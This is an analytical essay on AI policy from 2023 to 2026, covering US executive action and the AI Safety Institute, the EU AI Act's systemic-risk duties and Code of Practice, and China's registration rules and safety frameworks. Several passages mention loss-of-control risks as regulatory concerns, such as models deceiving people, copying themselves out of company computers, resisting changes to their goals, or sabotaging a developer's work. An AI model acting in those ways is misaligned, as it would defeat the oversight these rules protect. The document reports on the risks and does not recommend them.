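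AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. That is right for the order as a whole, but the reporting rules were an important exception because they bound private companies. Protections for workers and minorities, by contrast, relied on guidance, existing laws and rules for the government's own AI. The rules for government AI could be strict. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies that, from December, they must stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless they had tested it and put other safeguards in place, with some exceptions and waivers.

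The new mandatory duties for frontier developers in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI were in its national security provisions. Its civil rights provisions mattered far more to a federal agency buying software to screen benefit claims. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so these provisions had little time to work.

### The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 memorandum

On 1 November 2023, two days after the order and as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether the threat is not also existential for an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Harris used "existential" to describe the harms in the *Blueprint* as well as threats to humanity.

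The Commerce Department placed the institute inside NIST, a standards agency that does not police companies. The institute could not license a model, fine a developer or delay a release, and it needed the companies' permission to test anything. Its 2024 budget was up to $10 million, far less than the £100 million Britain had initially given its own frontier AI taskforce. In April 2024 the department appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping advanced AI under human control, as the institute's head of AI safety. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of one model from each company, covering biology, hacking and software development.

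A national security memorandum that Biden signed on 24 October 2024 made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models and gave it 180 days to seek tests of at least two of them before release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The memorandum assigned nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. A companion document forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons, much as the National Security Commission had recommended in 2021.

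The memorandum is probably the clearest sign from the Biden years that officials took autonomous AI seriously as a security problem. Yet its first aim was to keep the United States ahead in AI development. It directed federal agencies to adopt frontier models faster, protect American laboratories from spies and speed up the building of data centres. It evidently treated guarding against these systems and leading their development as compatible goals.

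### Who promoted the framing

Campaigners and company executives argued publicly that extinction was a policy problem. Others worked inside government, and some of them were paid by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had long supported work on extreme risks from AI. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for a fellowship that placed technology specialists in policy jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit, then took over the programme.

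In October 2023 *Politico* reported, in findings summarised by Lazzaro, that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. All three of Schumer's main partners on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits lend staff to government.

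Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered the charges in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their host offices decide the fellows' work, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Some fellows worked on subjects far from extinction, such as auditing AI tools for equity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a person close to Horizon as saying that some fellows were sceptical of apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake.

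Both sides may be right. A donor can influence policy without giving instructions, by choosing which kind of expertise to pay for. But a fellow's presence in an office is weak evidence that the fellow influenced what the office did. Blumenthal, for example, proposed a plan for licensing AI in September 2023. His fellow may have helped persuade him, but Altman had publicly recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee four months earlier.

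There is more direct evidence about the RAND Corporation, a large research institute with close links to the US military. According to the Washington Examiner, its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a key executive action expected the following week. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that month. Matheny had a reason to present RAND as influential, and he did not say which provisions it had shaped. The ordinary technology lobby also had much more money. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, while The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

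### Industry interest

Many critics found it suspicious that the people warning about AI were also selling it. A commentary in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer it offered was that a company gives up much less by warning of a hypothetical danger than by dealing with the harm its products already cause. Other critics suspected that large companies wanted strict rules because small rivals could not afford to follow them.

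Supporters of frontier regulation knew about this problem. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise might favour it. They wanted governments to have powers against abuses of market dominance and to support wide access to low-risk AI. They also wanted institutions that could resist private interests, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any of the proposals took effect. They suggested exempting models below a computing threshold to avoid overburdening small and academic developers. Altman similarly told the Senate hearing that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023).

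The accusations that OpenAI's warnings were empty and that it wanted strict rules to keep out rivals do not fit together very well. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a proposed California law that would have bound developers of frontier models, arguing that the matter belonged to Congress. This fits the first accusation better than the second. Neither explains people such as Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, or the academics who had raised the issue years before OpenAI had a product. The accusations are a good reason to distrust remedies that companies propose, but they have little bearing on whether the danger is real.

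### Speculation

The commentary in The Wire Science also called the risk low. Its author saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that forms hostile intentions or defeats every attempt to contain it. Regulating on the basis of such scenarios might waste money, slow useful research and give officials powers they could abuse.

Anderljung and colleagues granted that it was unclear whether models would develop a tendency to deceive their users, but thought it "rash to dismiss the possibility". Their main reply was that regulators need years to build expertise and write standards, and that if they wait for proof of a catastrophic capability, the proof may come from a catastrophe. The reporting rules in Biden's order were a fairly undemanding way to act on this argument, because they gave officials information and left companies free to build.

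Later events have weakened the objection more for some risks than for others. Several developers adopted extra safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in 2025, which suggests that this danger was no longer purely hypothetical two years after the order. The evidence on loss of control was weaker. A sceptic in 2023 could reasonably have accepted the order's provisions on weapons while doubting its clause on the evasion of human control.

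### Distraction from present harms

The most common objection in 2023 was that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The pause letter's first footnote cites a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four quickly published a statement rejecting the letter and arguing that regulators should focus on exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies.

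Part of this is a claim about public opinion, which researchers can test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about immediate harms such as bias, and others about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

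Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more overall. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

Hoes had described the existential scenario on social media as "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, which takes existential risk seriously, called the phrase inappropriate but pointed out that any bias it revealed would have made her finding less likely.

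The experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. There is also some evidence that extinction is a poor subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

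Worry about one risk need not reduce worry about another, but senators have limited time, and hours they spend on bioweapons are unavailable for biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on public opinion cannot settle whether Congress gave present harms less time as a result. The available evidence suggests that any effect was modest. Most of the Insight Forums and most of Biden's order dealt with subjects other than extinction risk, and some campaigners deliberately addressed present harms and future risks together. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for laws against both present harms and emerging threats.

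Congress passed no law on either extinction risk or the more immediate harms of AI. A Bloomberg column carried by the Taipei Times in September 2024 complained that the United States had enacted no federal AI regulation after almost two years of warnings about catastrophe, and that lawmakers had also done little about deepfakes, copyright or lost jobs. Warnings about extinction probably do not explain that inaction, because a broad privacy bill had already stalled in the House in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and when almost nobody in Congress was discussing human extinction.

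## The European Union: systemic risk in the AI Act, 2023–2026

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable AI models to look for and reduce large-scale dangers, which in practice include loss of control over AI. These duties are a small part of a law that mostly deals with uses and products. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include them, and in late 2023 the EU's three largest member states tried to keep them out of the law.

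### How general-purpose models entered the Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", then a common term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They would have to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. On 13 September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about the risk of extinction from AI almost word for word in her annual address to the Parliament. She also called for an international panel of scientists to advise on AI, and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers.

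Within two months, France and Germany were trying to remove the proposed rules on foundation models. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early because of this. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said that when he left the room, he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

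Italy joined France and Germany in a paper of 18 November 2023 that, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, asked for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law itself. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reports that the code would have carried no sanctions at first. Under the proposal, the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it (Fortune, 2023).

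Industrial policy explains much of the resistance. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a start-up backed by SAP and Bosch. France had Mistral, where Cédric O, a co-founder and former digital minister, handled lobbying. TIME reports that both companies had argued against regulating foundation models, and that large American companies had lobbied to weaken the Act throughout its development.

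The three governments also argued on principle that risks come from the way people apply AI and not from the technology. The Commission had reasoned similarly in 2021. But a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot realistically test whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen, and could not fix the model if it did. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that an Act that left out foundation models would be a historic failure.

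On 9 December 2023, negotiators reached a deal that subjected the most capable models to binding duties, backed by fines. France, Germany and Italy got their code, but as a way to meet the duties rather than replace them. The threshold for the strictest rules was also high enough that none of Mistral's models had reached it. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament complained that the case for European independence had benefited an American company.

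The United States probably influenced the result. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the computing threshold in President Biden's executive order became a benchmark for EU negotiators, who were working on their own rules at around the same time. They set their own threshold at a tenth of the US level. CSIS argues that American and European rules developed together, through many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners, and that neither side simply copied the other.

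### When a model falls under the systemic-risk rules

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every developer of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Only developers of models "with systemic risk" have safety duties.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of that part of the law, includes the definition of systemic risk. It has three elements:

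- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the model.

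This definition is relative to the most advanced models of the day. Suppose that only those models can now help someone attack a power grid, but in three years a model running on a laptop can do the same. The danger would be greater because many more people could use such a model, but it might fall outside the definition because it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

The Act also relies on training compute, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The ten thousand chips from the earlier examples would pass that in under twelve days. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. GPT-4 was probably above the Act's threshold, though well below Biden's.

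A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model below the threshold could therefore qualify if millions of Europeans let it operate their computers.

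The threshold has quickly become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance for these models said that estimates in 2025 suggested hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They had written the guidance for only five to 15 developers, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. CSIS counts around eighteen models above 10^25 operations in May 2026, using public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The threshold now also covers older large models that are no longer near the frontier. The European Commission can change the number, but its *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, still has 10^25.

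### How bad a harm the Act has in mind

The Act never mentions human extinction. *Recital 110*, a passage from the preamble reproduced by the European Commission, explains systemic risk. Its examples include biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", as well as discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction with serious effects on up to an entire city, community or field of activity.

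This upper limit is surprisingly low, given that von der Leyen had spoken of extinction three months before the deal. The limit has little legal effect, because the list is open-ended and a developer that must prevent the loss of a city must also prevent anything worse. But it suggests the legislators thought of systemic risk as something like a very large industrial accident. The drafters also credited "international approaches" with identifying the dangers from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which fits CSIS's account of how these ideas reached Brussels.

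Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act builds uncertainty about these risks into the law, as a flexible category that is hard to pin down, instead of resolving it. This is a fair description, since a developer reading only the Act would struggle to work out which risks to test for, or how much testing is enough. But a closed list written in 2023 would have been out of date before anyone enforced it. The legislators left the detail to a document that is easier to revise.

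### Four duties and a Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties under Article 55:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- **Mitigation.** They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use.
- **Incident reporting.** They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
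- **Security.** They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting over about nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The third, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk and is available in an annotated online edition from the Future of Life Institute. CSET calls this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

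Developers who sign this chapter must always assess four risks:

| Risk | What the Code covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Making it much easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or making attacks and accidents much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals |
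| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting |

Three of the Code's four systemic risks would be familiar to American national security officials, because Biden's order had used weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as its examples of dangerous capabilities. The EU added manipulation, which the Code links to democracy and fundamental rights.

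The Code treats other harms to rights less strictly. Signatories must consider a long list of possible risks, from discrimination and privacy to the environment and "non-human welfare", but only have to manage those they identify as systemic risks from their own model. So a signatory cannot skip loss of control, but it can conclude after a structured review that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. This nearly reverses the priorities that the common description attributes to Europe. However, other EU laws address discrimination but not loss of control.

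### How the Code works in practice

A signatory first writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers. For biological weapons, a company might put a model in the lowest tier if it only repeats textbook facts, in a higher one if it can guide a novice through laboratory work, and in the highest if it can design a new pathogen. The company tests the model during development and fully assesses it before release. It must leave a safety margin, since testers may miss some of the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. Before the model goes on the market, the company also sends the AI Office a report that includes its reasons for proceeding.

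The Code's security requirements are unusually specific. Signatories must protect their models against at least a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also guard against insiders, including AI models themselves, because a model might try to copy itself out of the company's computers. Sam Altman suggested testing for this scenario at the 2023 Senate hearing.

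For serious incidents, CSIS lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Putting a blackout ahead of a death makes more sense if the regime is concerned with harms that spread than if it ranks individual harms by severity.

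The Code's main weakness is that each company writes its own definition of an acceptable risk. The company has to justify its definition to the AI Office, but there is no common standard for, for example, how much help a model may give a would-be terrorist. Outside testing is meant to compensate for this. The Code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act, which does not require independent evaluators. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group working on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

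The Act also has difficulty covering models that a company never sells, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Code is broader, because signatories must also assess a model while they are developing it and consider their own use of it. Covering models before release matters a lot for loss of control, since a model could escape or sabotage its developer's work before any customer had access to it.

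### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also included Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had opposed regulation in 2023. Anthropic signed too. TechInformed noted that the first list contained no Chinese companies.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter, which covers loss of control, but rejected the other two, including the one on copyright, as overreach.

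The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties in the Act whether or not they sign it. The Code promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while other companies have to show that they comply by other adequate means. EU law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official European technical standard, but the Code carries no such presumption, so the Commission could in principle find that a signatory had broken the law. If it fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

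### How much of the Act is about systemic risk

The Act, as adopted in 2024, has 113 articles:

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Articles | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Social scoring, harmful manipulation and other prohibited practices | 1 | February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | Uses such as hiring and exam scoring, and AI in regulated products | 44 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
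| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 1 | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation and copyright for all, safety for the most capable | 6 | August 2025 |
| Supervision and fines for model developers | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 8 | August 2026 |
| Everything else | Definitions, support for innovation, national authorities, market surveillance and final provisions | 53 | Various dates |

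High-risk systems take up 39 percent of the Act's articles. General-purpose models take up 12 percent, even with supervision and fines included, and only three articles deal exclusively with systemic risk. Counting articles is a crude measure of importance, because many of the high-risk articles cover procedure, such as the approval of bodies that certify products, while the bans, which are among the Act's most important provisions, fit into a single article.

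The Act's fines are another rough guide to the EU's priorities. The maximum fine is seven percent of worldwide annual turnover for a company that uses a banned practice, such as social scoring, and three percent for a developer that fails to manage a systemic risk. Lawmakers evidently considered social scoring a more serious offence than carelessly testing whether a model could help someone make bioweapons, perhaps because companies that break a ban usually do so knowingly.

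On paper, therefore, the Act is still mainly about uses, products and rights. The dates in the table give a different impression.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach three percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the powers apply to any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

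No American federal agency had comparable powers under Biden's order. But the Commission plans to use its powers cautiously. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions with developers, and that this will not change in August. It reserves formal measures for cases in which discussion fails. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warns that enforcement could worsen already tense relations with large American companies, which is another reason for caution.

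Staffing may be a bigger constraint. The experts behind the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They praised the existing staff but wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow frontier developments. They contrasted the Commission's slow recruitment with Britain's AI Security Institute, which enforces no law but pays technical experts well and sends recruiters to California. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, legislators again called on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff, but they didn't set a number.

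### The Digital Omnibus: delays and a new ban

That amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and exam scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The Commission can now fine a developer for ignoring the risk of losing control of its AI, while the Act's detailed requirements for hiring software do not apply for another year. The duties currently in force could therefore give the impression that Europe cares more about frontier risk than about discrimination at work.

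The official reason for delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules was that technical standards were late and member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law also already covers some of the affected uses, such as hiring software. Cost mattered too. The Commission had promised an "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act, and the postponed rules affect a very large number of European businesses, while the systemic-risk rules affect a handful of companies, most of them American. Postponing the high-risk rules therefore gave European industry much more relief than weakening the rules on frontier models would have.

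Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned selling or using AI systems to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "nudification" apps made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Cartoons and consensual images remain legal. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, many of them women.

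The Code of Practice mentions non-consensual intimate images as an example of a possible risk, but not among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The harm that led the EU to act fastest in 2026 had identifiable victims and obviously violated their dignity, and the EU responded by prohibiting a particular use of AI. This is much closer to the approach of the 2021 proposal than to the systemic-risk rules.

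### Competitiveness and the Dublin discussion

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Competitiveness was a central subject, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion, and that it needed at least €500 billion for its broader goal of technological sovereignty. Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe could fall further behind without immediate action. According to EUbusiness, the envoy's plan would raise Europe's share of global computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030.

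In 2023, von der Leyen warned of extinction from AI and offered start-ups supercomputers in the same speech. The EU has since acted on both subjects, and it called for global rules on AI in 2026, but competitiveness now seems to have priority for leaders' time and public money. The 200 staff that experts requested to carry out the AI Act would cost very little compared with €30 billion.

Europe can invest in computing without sacrificing safety. If a European company uses a gigafactory to develop a frontier model, it will have to follow the systemic-risk rules. If that model were dangerous, the Commission would have to decide whether to restrict it, even though European governments had spent years trying to create such a company. That would be a harder test of the Commission's priorities than enforcing the same rules against OpenAI or Google.

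## China: stability, development and loss of control, 2023–2026

In China, a company must register a public AI service with the state and test it before launch. The tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and unfair treatment of consumers. The EU does not require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, although the Commission may restrict the model afterwards. Since 2024 Chinese officials have written more about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, but mainly in guidance that has no legal force. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

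### Registration before release

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Providers must complete a security assessment and register before launching any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a category taken from the older algorithm rules that covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The algorithm rules allowed companies to file up to ten working days after launch.

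*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that a company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024.

Like the algorithm rules, the measures do not apply to a model that its developer never offers to the public in mainland China. This makes sense for a rule about public opinion, because a model without an audience cannot influence anyone, but it means the measures do not cover loss of control before launch.

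### What the tests look for

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out tests for these principles. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it describes an adequate assessment, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to register.

An earlier version, from February 2024, listed 31 risks. Eight were violations of core socialist values (a category that includes promoting terrorism and inciting subversion), nine were kinds of discrimination, five were commercial offences, seven concerned individual rights, and two concerned accuracy and reliability in services such as medical advice. Each company had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers drew at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable.

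The company also needed two lists of at least 500 questions each. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on one list and no more than 5 percent of those on the other, which included questions about China's political system and history. So a company could not pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

A pass mark of 90 percent is better suited to harms that add up, such as insults or slanted history, than to weapons of mass destruction, where one correct answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause a disaster. None of the 31 risks is specifically about CBRN weapons or loss of control, although a question about making nerve gas would probably count under terrorism or violence. Outside the list, the 2024 document advised developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but it set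 no test for any of these. Zhang and colleagues, who want Chinese regulators to do more about catastrophic risk, conclude that the current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

Labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated material that could mislead people, and a second label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for these labels and warn viewers about suspected AI content. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Unlike the testing standard, the technical standard for labels is mandatory. According to Caixin Global, China's tools are effective against malicious use and technical failure, but less developed for problems such as job losses.

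More recent rules also concern the effects of AI services on their users. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers one example. (*AI Safety in China* is a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that promotes work on severe risks.)

### How severe risks entered official texts

In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for an AI safety oversight system. Sheehan thinks they had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The call was one clause in a long decision on reform, and it committed officials to build the system but placed no duty on companies.

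Two months later, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency team published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It covered weapons and loss of human control, along with more ordinary risks. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also proposed grading risks by where a system works, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Under such a scheme, an AI agent that runs part of a power grid would be graded as riskier than an equally capable one that books restaurant tables.

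Between these two versions, in April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". *Kekong*, the word for "controllable", can mean that people are able to control an AI system. But in industrial policy, "independent and controllable" means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, and much of Xi's message that day was about self-reliance in chips and software. *Shikong*, the word for loss of control in Framework 2.0, is a clearer sign of concern about AI systems themselves.

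| Text | Date | Wording | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party plenum decision | July 2024 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish an AI safety oversight system") | Officials, politically |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | 人工智能安全 ("AI security"), in a list with earthquakes and infectious diseases | Government bodies |
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo | April 2025 | 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable") | Officials, politically |
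| Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control") | Nobody |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | October 2025 | 加强风险监测评估和安全监管 ("strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight") | The state, in general terms |
| Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | 自我递归提升 ("recursive self-improvement") | Nobody |

Zhang and colleagues read the emergency plan as a sign that Beijing is seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That reading is reasonable, but the same list includes network data security, so AI's inclusion does not prove that planners expect mass deaths. Zhang and colleagues also set a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe, at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. China could prepare thoroughly for emergencies of that size even if no one in its government believed in extinction risk.

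TC260's emergency guide for generative AI, finished in September 2025, is also guidance, but it is more practical. It sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and follows the four phases China uses for floods and epidemics. If attackers tampered with a chatbot, for example, the provider should already have a plan and automatic monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs. It should then contain the attack, restore the service and review its response.

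The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table. Its new article on AI is a promise that the state will support research and computing infrastructure and improve oversight, so an AI company could hardly violate it.

### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, contains the strongest technical language so far. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, and that its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. The preface calls for vigilance. On the next page, the framework calls innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务).

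The drafters also responded to Xi, who opened a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with four questions for humanity, beginning with how to get along with thinking machines. They promise in the preface to look for the right answers. Some of the new wording may therefore reflect political deference, but the practical changes have a more technical origin. Version 3.0 treats AI agents and robots as separate sources of risk because a mistake by an agent that can act on its own may cause damage outside the computer.

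Such guidance can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described the framework as a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. He also thought following it would earn customers' trust.

In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from the internet regulator's technical centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Such tests are more basic than one for whether a model would resist being shut down. A separate TC260 report on agents proposed eight new standards. According to AI Safety in China, the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it includes some limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

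### Safety bodies and company promises

China's closest equivalent to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to those institutes, AI Safety in China reported. It is a network of existing organisations and cannot give orders to companies. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that a new China-led international organisation would take over the association's role abroad. According to the same article, the internet regulator keeps its influence over domestic AI policy through TC260's annual frameworks. That gives the regulator a bureaucratic reason to keep finding new risks, whatever its officials believe.

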